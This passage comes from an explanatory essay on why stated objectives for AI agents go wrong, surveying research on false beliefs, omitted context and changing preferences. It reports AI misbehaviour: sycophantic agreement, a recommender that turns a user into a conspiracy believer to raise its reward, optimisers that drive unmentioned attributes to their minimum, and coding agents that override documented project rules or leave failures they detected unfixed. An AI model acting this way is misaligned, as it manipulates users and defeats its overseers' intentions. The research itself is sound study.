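Sikes and Sreedharan tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, all open models well behind the strongest available in 2026. None of them asked a question unless told to. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that knew the person's true goals answered them. In wording A of the final request, the researchers said that the person's goals might differ from the stated ones, and in wording B they said that the robot had only some of the person's goals. The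 table gives the percentage of fully correct answers, first without questions and then with them.

| Domain | Gemma, wording A | Gemma, wording B | Qwen, wording A | Qwen, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
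| Satellite | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

Questions helped a great deal in Blocksworld, but with wording A they made Qwen worse in the other four domains. One reason is that the models started adding goals the person didn't have. In Rovers with wording A, the share of Qwen's answers that contained extra goals rose from 5% to 34%. Mistral finished enough problems for a comparison only in Blocksworld, where its share rose from 3% to 7% with wording A and to 15% with wording B. Llama finished so few that Sikes and Sreedharan left it out of the second experiment. Gemma and Qwen also ran out of time or space on some problems, so the two figures in each cell don't always cover exactly the same problems.

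DeepSeek's answers also made the test of questioning imperfect. It often listed the person's goals outright, which left the other model little to work out. At other times it gave false information, such as that the robot's goal list was already complete.

Both papers describe the problem as one of false beliefs about the agent, but their experiments mostly vary beliefs about the world. In Sikes and Sreedharan's experiments, the person and the robot share the same description of what each action does but differ about the starting situation. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's, the simulated people's errors are mostly about obstacles, terrain and paths, so they would give the same bad directions to another robot or a human courier. The results are therefore better evidence on false beliefs about the world than on misjudgments of what an agent can do or how it will choose.

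### Stating, checking and reporting

Jackson's remedy is to write down the assertions about the environment and review them with people who know the domain. Engineers need only the assertions they use to get from the specification to the requirement. For the lift there are only a few, including the stopping distance. A complete list could be endless, and Jackson accepts that any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions.

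Van Lamsweerde suggests paying more attention to hypotheses and expectations than to laws of nature, which are safe to rely on. Hypotheses that usually hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, may stop holding as the world changes. Expectations about people, such as that drivers press the accelerator when they want to move off, may need training or written procedures to make them true. A user typing a one-line request can't practically do this work, so the agent has to work out which facts the request depends on.

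An agent can check some of those facts before it acts, as when the bank's agent looks up the balance. It can check others while it acts. For example, a lift that measured where it stopped could detect that the stopping distance had grown and switch the motor off earlier. But checking works only for facts the machine can observe. Jackson gives the example of a passenger who requests a floor and then gets out early. An ordinary lift can't cancel the request because it can't detect which passenger has left.

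Checks also rest on their own assumptions. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open. According to Jackson, the indicator reported whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve, so it was right only if the valve responded to the current. The A320's conditions also checked whether the aircraft had landed. The computers had too little time to consult anyone, but a rule that used more signals might have recognised the landing sooner, since the recorded height above the ground stayed between 0 and 2 feet throughout the nine seconds. Engineers would have to show that such a rule was safe on every other flight. The commission instead recommended studying an emergency override that would let the crew use the devices when the computers' assessment of the situation was wrong.

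When an agent has time to ask a question, the wording matters, because a misinformed person answers from the same false belief that led to the bad instruction. If the bank's agent asks "shall I pay the rent now?", the user who wrongly thinks their salary has arrived will say yes. Mechergui and Sreedharan partly avoid this by asking about results instead of actions. The supervisor who confused the two switches still knows they want the safe state. But people often want a result because of something else they believe, and that belief can also be false. An owner might tell the robot to keep out of the kitchen only because they think the floor is wet, when it dried an hour ago.

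Neither experiment could reveal this weakness. Mechergui and Sreedharan looked up each answer in the true list of expectations, and DeepSeek received the person's true goals but not their false beliefs about the starting situation. Real users might give worse answers than those in either experiment.

It is better for the agent to report the mismatch before asking for a decision. The bank's agent, for example, would show the user the resulting balance. The user then corrects their belief before answering. The agent also needs to know less about the user's beliefs than Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm does, because it can report the facts its plan depends on without knowing which ones the user has wrong. However, a complicated plan depends on many facts, and a user who has to read them all may stop reading.

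### When the agent is the one who is wrong

All these remedies assume that the agent knows the facts better than the writer. But agents can also have false beliefs, and *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how such a belief can sustain itself. Its example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

Suppose users approve of 80% of honest replies and 60% of replies that merely agree with them. An agent that knew these rates would be honest. But suppose the agent can only consider approval rates for honesty and agreement that add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it is always honest, it sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and stays honest. An agent that starts with a mixture of the two ends up agreeing if more than 75%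 of its initial replies are agreement. In this model, the agent is certain to end up honest only if users approve of more than half of honest replies and fewer than half of agreeable ones. Xu and colleagues also ran experiments on six families of language models, and report behaviour that fits their predictions.

The writer in this example may have no false beliefs. An honest policy scores best under the feedback, so the stated objective was adequate and the failure comes from what the agent learned. If users had instead approved of 80% of agreeable replies and 60% of honest ones, the best policy would have been to agree with them, and this would have been a specification failure even if the agent understood its users perfectly.

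An agent's own false beliefs also limit how well it can deal with the writer's. Mechergui and Sreedharan's guarantee holds only if the robot's map is right. If the robot and its owner both wrongly think the hall is clear, their maps agree, so the robot has no reason to ask and will find the boxes when it reaches them. If only the robot is wrong, it may ask its owner to choose between the nursery and the kitchen even though the hall is open. An agent that reports a mismatch should therefore say where its information comes from. A bank user who reads that the account held £900 at midnight can reply that their salary arrived this morning.

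## Context that was left out

A writer can be right about both the agent and the world and still state the wrong objective by leaving out relevant context, as when the bank user didn't think to mention their credit card.

Writers omit some things because they take them for granted, like the water in the tea, and others because they never thought of them, like a vase in the robot's way. This difference affects the counterfactual test, because an owner reminded about the vase would probably change the instruction, while a tea drinker reminded about the water would still think it went without saying.

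### What goes without saying

A short instruction is usually enough for another person. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring a worker to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box. The agreement doesn't mention vases, but if one appears in her path, she walks around it. Law and custom add implied terms to the written ones, so if she broke the vase she might have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Her employer can rely on these terms when deciding what to write down. A robot rewarded for each box has no such implied terms, and will knock the vase over if that is quicker.

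They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will have to draw on norms outside the reward. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because whether an agent may break a vase depends on the situation. If the agent is carrying medical equipment that injured patients need at once, perhaps nobody cares about the vase. But the patients might hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would anger the gods. So the agent would have to predict what the people around it would condemn.

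Norms fill only some gaps. Any competent helper knows that tea contains water, but no custom determines which card a particular user pays the rent with. If the user doesn't mention the card because they assume the agent knows, the omission rests on a false belief about the agent. Leaving out something one takes for granted therefore often borders on a false belief about the agent, while leaving out something one never thought of borders on a false belief about the world.

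### Forgetting lava and believing there is none

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths rather than grass where it can. Her reward covers dirt, grass and the target. The robot later comes to lava, for which she set no penalty, and drives straight in. In some passages Alice expects only the three kinds of terrain, which sounds like a false belief about the world. In another she forgets that lava might exist, which sounds like omitted context.

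Ruling lava out and never considering it are arguably the same thing, since either way Alice plans for a world without lava and writes the same reward. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework, her human model has no lava in it in either case, and nothing in the model distinguishes the two.

However, Alice would respond differently to a question in the two states of mind. Suppose a colleague asks her, "What if there's lava?" If she knows that the site is next to a volcano but was busy thinking about the lawn, the question is enough to make her add a penalty. If she has read a survey that wrongly rules out lava, she replies that there isn't any and leaves the reward alone. Her mistake in that case is a false belief, because only a new fact, such as seeing the lava, would change what she wrote.

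An Alice who has never considered lava and has no information about it is harder to classify. If a penalty takes one line of code, she will probably add it to be safe, so a reminder is enough. If the robot would need an expensive new sensor, she may decide that lava is too unlikely to bother with, and only a report of actual lava would change her mind. The test therefore classifies the same state of mind differently depending on how easy the precaution is to add. A reminder also works only if she already knows what lava is. If she had never heard of it, she would first have to learn what it is, which is new information about the world.

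Forgetting lava is therefore different from believing there is none, although the border is blurred. The difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A checklist of hazards helps the Alice who forgot, but the Alice who trusts the survey needs a better survey, because she will tick the box for lava and carry on.

For a robot interpreting the reward, the difference matters much less. Neither Alice considered lava and decided to allow it, so the robot would be wrong to treat the missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, bigger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer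 peanuts.

In one experiment, a simulated person had to demonstrate a route across a grid with lava in it, but considered only routes that finished at the goal. A better route avoided the lava and finished elsewhere. The person therefore demonstrated a long route that touched the lava, and the robot learned a badly wrong reward because it assumed the person had considered and rejected the better route. In tests with random sets of options, wrong assumptions of this kind usually made no difference to the robot's performance, but a few made it much worse.

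### Reading a reward in its setting

Inverse reward design is a way for a robot to avoid this mistake. The robot treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the setting for which the designer wrote it. The probability that w is the true reward, given the stated one, is

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

w lists the points for each kind of terrain, and P(w) is how plausible that list was beforehand. The robot works out how it would behave under the stated reward in the designer's setting, and φ counts the squares of each terrain it would cross. The product w·φ is the number of points this behaviour would earn if w were the true reward. β reflects how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If it is 0, the designer chooses at random and the stated reward gives no evidence of what the designer wanted. Z(w) adds up the same exponential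 for every reward the designer could have stated, so the fraction is the probability that a designer who wanted w would have stated this one.

Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. Her reward function gives −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. She set no value for lava, so the code gives it 0. The robot takes the dirt route because it scores −4, while the grass route scores −6. For simplicity, suppose β = 1 and Alice could have stated only one other reward function, which would have sent the robot over the grass.

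If dirt and grass really are worth −1 and −3 to her, the probability that she would state this reward is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If grass is really no worse than dirt, the grass route costs only 2 points and the probability is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.12. The true value of lava doesn't affect either figure, because the training map has no lava. With four candidates that were equally plausible at the start, the results are:

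| True value of dirt, grass and lava | Probability that Alice would state this reward | Probability of the candidate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, 0 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| −1, −3, −10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| −1, −3, +10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| −1, −1, 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The robot has learned something about grass but nothing about lava. Suppose it has to choose between a route across two squares of lava and a route across five squares of dirt. Under Alice's literal reward, the lava route scores 0 and the dirt route −5, so the robot would take the lava. Averaging over the candidate rewards gives the same result, because the good and bad possibilities for lava cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. In that case, the lava route scores −20 and the dirt route −5, so the robot takes the dirt.

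In the grid-world experiments, robots that planned this way reliably avoided lava when they had a label for each kind of terrain. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and Alice's reward was a formula fitted to readings from safe ground. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, which made the inference harder because the robot had to both find a reward that matched the behaviour Alice wanted and work out how uncertain to be about it.

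Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as firmly as it avoids lava. They suggest it should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method also works only if the robot knows which setting the designer had in mind and the omitted thing is missing from that setting. If the dirt route on Alice's training map had crossed lava that she overlooked, the formula would have treated her reward as evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm, which could send a robot past the forgotten baby, has the same weakness, and their test against a reduced version of inverse reward design doesn't show which method handles omissions better.

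### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

An agent may reduce what the writer left out of its objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, such as a website's revenue and content diversity. People want more of each, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually requires reducing another. The agent's reward depends on only some of the attributes. If the agent settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce it further to increase a rewarded one.

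A small example satisfies the conditions of their main theorem. The operators of a video site care about watch time and accuracy. For each of these, gaining a unit halves the harm from having too little, and losing a unit doubles it. If t is watch time and a is accuracy, the total harm is 2⁻ᵗ + 2⁻ᵃ. Because space on the page is limited, t + a can't exceed 0. The operators reward the site's ranking system for watch time alone.

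| Watch time | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.03 + 32 = 32.03 |

The site improves at first because it had too little watch time. It then loses everything it gained, and further optimisation makes it steadily worse. A designer who checked the results early would see only the improvement.

The theorem has two conditions. First, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact.) The site would not meet this condition if its value were t + a, because swapping accuracy for watch time would then leave the total unchanged. The swap becomes harmful here because each extra unit of watch time adds less value than the one before, while each lost unit of accuracy does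 more harm. Second, an unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. If accuracy could never drop below −1, the system would stop at a watch time of 1 and a harm of 2.5, which is better than where it started. When both conditions hold, the damage from any incomplete reward that increases with the attributes it mentions eventually grows without limit as the floor on an unmentioned attribute gets lower.

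The result is the same whatever the reason the attribute is missing. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommendation system deliberately leave out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure. For such cases, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest borrowing a remedy from economics, which is to weaken the reward for what can be measured. For example, schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores, because a bonus draws effort away from things that are hard to score, such as creative problem-solving.

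Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. In one, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in the reward is a real gain. On the video site, this prevents the disaster but also the early improvement. At a watch time of −2 and an accuracy of 2, the system can't raise watch time without lowering accuracy, so the harm stays at 4.25. Making a robot protect many attributes that nobody has written down is also difficult.

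The other remedy is to keep revising the reward, each time including the attributes that currently matter most. The site would reward watch time until both attributes reached 0 and then stop the system. This guarantees improvement only if the system never gives up accuracy without gaining watch time and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it.

### Evidence in the surroundings

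People instructing an AI often forget to tell it not to break a vase, because nobody has ever broken the vase. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people easily overlook preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. They compare this to the frame problem in early AI research, which is that a description of an action has to cover everything that stays the same as well as what changes. But if people have been living in a room, its condition is evidence of what they want.

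Suppose Alice has crossed a room five times, and each crossing would have had a 50% chance of breaking the vase in the middle if she didn't care about it. The probability that the vase is still intact is then 1/32 if she doesn't care, and close to 1 if she does. A robot that initially thought the two equally likely should be about 97% sure that she cares once it sees the intact vase. It can't use the carpet's condition to infer whether she cares about the carpet, because the carpet looks the same whether or not she avoided it.

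The algorithm simulates what Alice might have done before the robot arrived, finds the reward that makes the present state of the room most likely, and adds it to the reward she stated. This can work better than avoiding change. In one test, the robot's stated task is to go to a door, and a toy train nearby will stop unless it gets a new battery. Methods that penalise side effects leave the batteries alone, so the train stops. The algorithm infers from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wants the train to keep running, and the robot delivers the next battery on time.

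The inference works only for things that Alice had a chance to affect. In another test, the robot knew that she had started in a corner and would never have passed the vase. The intact vase was therefore no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, and it left the vase intact. Shah and colleagues give the oxygen in the atmosphere as another example, since people want it although nobody put it there. Their robot also had an exact model of its small world and a hand-written list of features to consider, and a household robot would have neither.

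This problem is easier for a bank's agent. If a user has made their last twelve rent payments by card, that record is good evidence that they want to do so again, whether they left this out because they took it for granted or because they forgot.

Other wishes go unstated because the writer expects them to come true automatically. Tulli and colleagues give the example of a tourist who asks how to reach an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route will cross the river and pass through the city centre, both of which they want to see. The agent plans a trip underground. A reminder to mention the river wouldn't have helped, since the tourist would have answered that any route has to cross it anyway. They needed to learn about the metro, so by the counterfactual test the source of the failure is a false belief about the world, even though it looks like an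 omission.

Their method requires the agent to know only a set of maps that the tourist might have. On each map, the agent looks for bottlenecks, which are places that every route to the museum passes through. A tourist with that map might want to visit these places without having said so. If the agent can visit all of them on the way, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it first asks about the places it can't reach at all, because if the tourist insists on one of those, no plan will work and it can stop asking. It then chooses questions that keep the expected total number of questions as low as possible.

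In simulated 4 × 4 grids, the agent asked an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about every candidate. On 8 × 8 grids, it asked 3.2 instead of 11.6 in three of the four kinds of environment. No real users took part, and the method assumes users can recognise an unstated wish when the agent names it. That assumption seems reasonable for a landmark, but less so for a technical requirement the user doesn't understand.

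### How much people leave out

Language models can draw on far more background knowledge than these robots, but they still don't reliably meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that included some of 60 plausible requirements and omitted others, across three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unmentioned requirement more than 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather.

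The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may guess more of the unmentioned requirements. But the guesses were also unstable. Between one version of a model and the next, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unmentioned requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A developer who had left that requirement out would have seen the product get worse without changing the prompt.

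*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 records of real users working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. By looking at the project, the agent could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

They then built 64 tasks in which the agent can discover every missing requirement from the code, the records or a test run. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The user would have changed this instruction if given either a new fact (what the logs contain) or a reminder (a colleague asking whether each order should be charged only once). The benchmark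 therefore mixes omitted context with false beliefs about the world.

Each task has five requirements, and the user's first instruction never covers more than two. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which four of the stronger models met all five:

| Model | Follows the short instruction literally | Treats it as evidence | Treats it as evidence, with up to four attempts | Has the full specification |
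|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |

Telling the models to look beyond the instruction helped, but on the first attempt they still did far worse than when everything was written down. Between attempts, a simulated user reported problems such as a double charge, and the models often fixed the reported instance without finding the rule behind it. Making agents write a plan first didn't raise the success rate for any of the three models tested, because the agents tended to stop exploring too early.

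The agent often had the relevant information. In 21 of 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent ran a test that showed the violation, but it never corrected the problem. In 25, it replaced a documented project rule with its own, and in 10, it followed a user's mistaken belief that the records contradicted. Agents did worse on research tasks than on programming tasks. A missing requirement in a program tends to cause a visible failure, while an experiment without a proper control still runs normally.

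Agents could also ask for missing details, but they seldom know when to. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested agents on programming tasks with details removed and found that models struggle to distinguish incomplete instructions from complete ones. When the agents did interact with the user, their performance improved by up to 74% over working alone. None of the four open models that Sikes and Sreedharan tested asked anything unless told to, so noticing that information is missing may matter more than being able to use the answer.

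### Choosing a remedy

Caution works best when the omitted thing is unfamiliar and easy to avoid, such as lava that an agent can go around. It doesn't help an agent choose whether to pay the rent from the current account or by credit card, because both are ordinary and neither is safer in general. The agent needs to know something about this user, and past payments are the obvious place to look.

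If agents could have inferred 52% of the later requirements in Liu and colleagues' records, the other 48% still had to come from the user. Users can write such requirements down once, in a file of project rules or a note that the rent goes on the card, for the agent to read before each task. This helps with habits and preferences that users know well but keep forgetting to repeat, though it does little for things they have never thought of, at least until the first failure reveals them.

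Writing down everything would be a mistake, however. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also dropped ones that didn't, such as mentioning transport options. Developers didn't seem to choose well what to include, since models would have met 65.2% of the requirements in existing prompts without being told. Using an algorithm to select which requirements to state improved accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

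Standing notes are therefore best used for conditions and personal habits that a model is unlikely to guess. Developers can leave out what the model already does, as long as they keep testing for it after each update. Yang and colleagues also suggest dividing requirements among the parts of a larger system, so no part has to follow them all. A bank could store the note about the card with the landlord's payment details, where the agent would read it only when paying the rent.

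## Preferences that change after the objective is stated

A standing note that was complete and correct when a user wrote it can be wrong by the time an agent acts on it. Suppose the bank user records that their rent goes on the credit card. A year later they are warier of debt and would rather pay from their current account, but they don't think to change the note, and the agent charges the card. The user understood the agent, had the facts right and left nothing out when they wrote the note, but their preference has since changed.

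### What counts as a change of preference

Most changes of preference have nothing to do with AI. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives examples of people whose values change because of a choice, such as becoming a parent, because of an outside event, such as a serious diagnosis, or as they get older. Some changes are much quicker. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger alters how impatient people are, and that people who plan to wait for a larger reward often switch to a smaller, immediate one as the moment approaches. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

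Changes that come from learning more are harder to classify. Suppose the bank user regrets paying the rent early because a garage tells them on the 28th that their car needs an expensive repair. If the car was already faulty on the 26th, they paid under a false belief about the world. If it broke down on the 27th, they had wrongly assumed that no large bill was coming. In both cases they would have given a different instruction had they known the repair was coming, so this isn't a preference change under the counterfactual test.

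Experience makes this distinction hard to draw. Pettigrew has watched friends become parents and begin to prefer time with their child to time with their friends. One could say that they discovered what parenthood is like, or that they came to value different things, and it isn't clear what evidence would decide between the two.

An agent can also change what its user wants. For example, Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Unlike in the other cases, this change may improve the agent's score.

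### Modelling a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. The standard model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process (MDP), has only one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward MDP allows for several and has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of "cognitive states" of the person, Θ, each of which covers anything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
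- a set of actions, A
- a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ

Under the transition function, the agent's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each reward function applies to every situation, including those in which the person would have a different cognitive state, so it can represent someone's objection now to something they would enjoy after being manipulated.

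In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories each day or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking them. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and if the system stops, he returns to his original views. With the numbers that Carroll and colleagues give for a mathematically identical example, Bob would rate each day as follows:

| Bob's views | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
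|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's daily ratings, each based on his views at the start of that day. Over five days, doing nothing scores 5 × 10 = 50. Showing him conspiracy theories every day scores −100 on the first day, when he still dislikes them, and 100 on each of the other four, for a total of 300. The system therefore gets a higher total by changing Bob's views, although Bob would rate those five days at −500 by his original views. Showing him conspiracy theories gives the higher total from three days onwards, when it scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30.

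One might object that the sum is meaningless, because it assumes that −100 from the original Bob and 100 from the believer are on the same scale. Perhaps the original Bob should have said −1,000. But if he may exaggerate to protect himself, so may the believer, and there is no obvious limit for either. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a reason to doubt the sum, but recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time effectively compute something like it.

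### Eight ways to judge the agent

To say what the system should do, someone has to decide which of Bob's preferences judge each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Notion of alignment | How it judges the system | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by what the person wants at that step | He becomes a believer | It pays to make people easier to please |
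| Final reward | Every step by what the person wants at the end | He becomes a believer | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Every step by what the person wanted at the start | Nothing | It can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by what the person would have wanted without the system | Nothing | It can't favour improvements on that natural course |
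| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter the course of the person's preferences | Nothing | It rules out welcome influence |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by what the person wants now | Nothing | It ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one chosen set of preferences | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

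(UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". Among the policies that qualify, ParetoUD picks one that no other qualifying policy could improve on for one set of preferences without doing worse for another.)

Several notions that protect Bob fail in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If an assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it. Under initial reward, the assistant should keep encouraging him, because his original self wanted this. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Myopic reward fails with clickbait, which pleases readers at first but later leaves them disillusioned. And if Bob had already been a believer when the system first measured his preferences, initial reward would favor keeping him one.

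The cautious notions fail differently, by ruling out some helpful influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her. But her ratings are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. Real-time and final reward nudge Diana and convert Bob, while constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both alone.

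A designer can separate the two cases by favouring the original Bob and the energetic Diana, but this requires a judgement, not contained in the numbers, about which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, though they note that people help one another acceptably without one.

### Whose intention did the agent miss?

If a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, an agent cannot satisfy both. Philosophers and economists have defended at least four views about which preferences should count.

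Some people state an objective because they expect to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user with health problems who tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling studied choices like this, which people would make differently in advance if they could keep themselves from changing their minds later. His examples include staying awake and spending on binges. If the later wish is a lapse, the assistant serves the user by ignoring it.

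Favouring the earlier self is harder when the later one is calm. The Prindle Institute (2022) retells Parfit's thought experiment about a young Russian socialist who commits the estates he will inherit to the peasants, knowing that his ideals may fade. Pettigrew argues for giving earlier selves like this one some weight. He describes Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician, giving up time with friends to practise and to study at school. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics. She has a university place only because of those sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks she owes the selves who made them some consideration, though he doesn't settle how much.

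However, people can usually release themselves from their own plans. The Prindle Institute gives the example of a pledge to get up at six, which one can revoke if still awake at midnight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* compares an obligation one can escape at will to "a prison with an open gate". Bagchi (2025), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, goes further and treats fickleness as a valuable human trait. She argues that because people keep revising their values, binding commitments favour older values over newer ones.

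The later self also has to live with the result, and may be wiser. If a person's values are estimates of what is really worthwhile, the later estimate should already take into account whatever the earlier self knew. Pettigrew sets out this reasoning but rejects the theory of value behind it. He also describes a case where later approval is a bad guide. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she had them, but this hardly seems a reason not to wait. Later approval is an even worse guide when the agent has produced it, as with Bob.

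A third view is that what counts is what the person would want if they were better informed. This works well in Bob's case if the conspiracy theories are false. But no one can consult this ideal self, so the designer has to guess. Carroll and colleagues note that one philosophical version of it, Roderick Firth's ideal observer, would have to be omniscient. Better information may not settle the matter either, because conflicting preferences need not rest on a mistake. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that, once retired, he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

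One could instead follow the wishes a person holds longest. This discounts hunger and passing temptation, and it fits Kanwal and Tran's description of preferences as layered, with abstract values that outlast momentary wants. But by this rule, Blandine should join a band because she wanted to for years. The rule would also frustrate Pettigrew's Giang, who has always valued seriousness and wishes he valued it a little less.

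Pettigrew proposes compromising by taking a weighted average of what the different selves value, but choosing the weights is difficult. In a post on OUPblog, he imagines writing a will he can never change while expecting to become right-wing with age. He abhors those views and wouldn't give them full weight, but discounting future selves for disagreeing with him would be parochial. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who sets new weights at each decision could end up with plans that contradict each other.

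Someone classifying a failure can record that the agent did what the user wanted at one time but not at another, without deciding which wish should count. An agent's designer does have to decide. For everyday instructions, the later wish seems the better default because the instruction is the user's to withdraw. The case for following the earlier wish is stronger if the user said beforehand that it should survive a change of mind, or if the agent caused the change.

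### Whether it belongs in the list

The other three sources explain why a writer stated the wrong objective, but in this case the objective was right when the writer stated it. One could therefore call the result a maintenance failure, meaning that the mistake came long after the instruction was written, when nobody updated it.

But a standing instruction applies each time an agent acts on it. When the agent charges the card a year later, it does what the user stated but not what the user now wants. This is a specification failure under the definition used here if we compare the statement with the user's intention at the time of the action. This source of failure also has its own remedy. Better information or a reminder on the day of writing would not have helped the bank user, but a later prompt to review the note might have.

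This reply covers only cases where an objective is still in force after its writer has stopped wanting it, and the writer couldn't easily have foreseen the change. It doesn't clearly cover the user who paid the rent on the 26th and regretted it on the 28th, because the agent had finished before anything changed. "Regret" seems a better word for that than "specification failure". If the user had told the agent about the change and it charged the card anyway, that would be an execution failure. If the user could easily have foreseen the change, as with a diet meant to last a month, the failure is omitted context, because they left out an end date.

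How to classify a change that the agent causes also depends on who counts as the writer of the objective. Bob's preferences changed, but the developer who rewarded the system for pleasing him never changed their mind. The developer probably held a false belief about the agent, assuming that it would respond to Bob's tastes rather than alter them. Describing the failure as a false belief is more useful for repairing the system.

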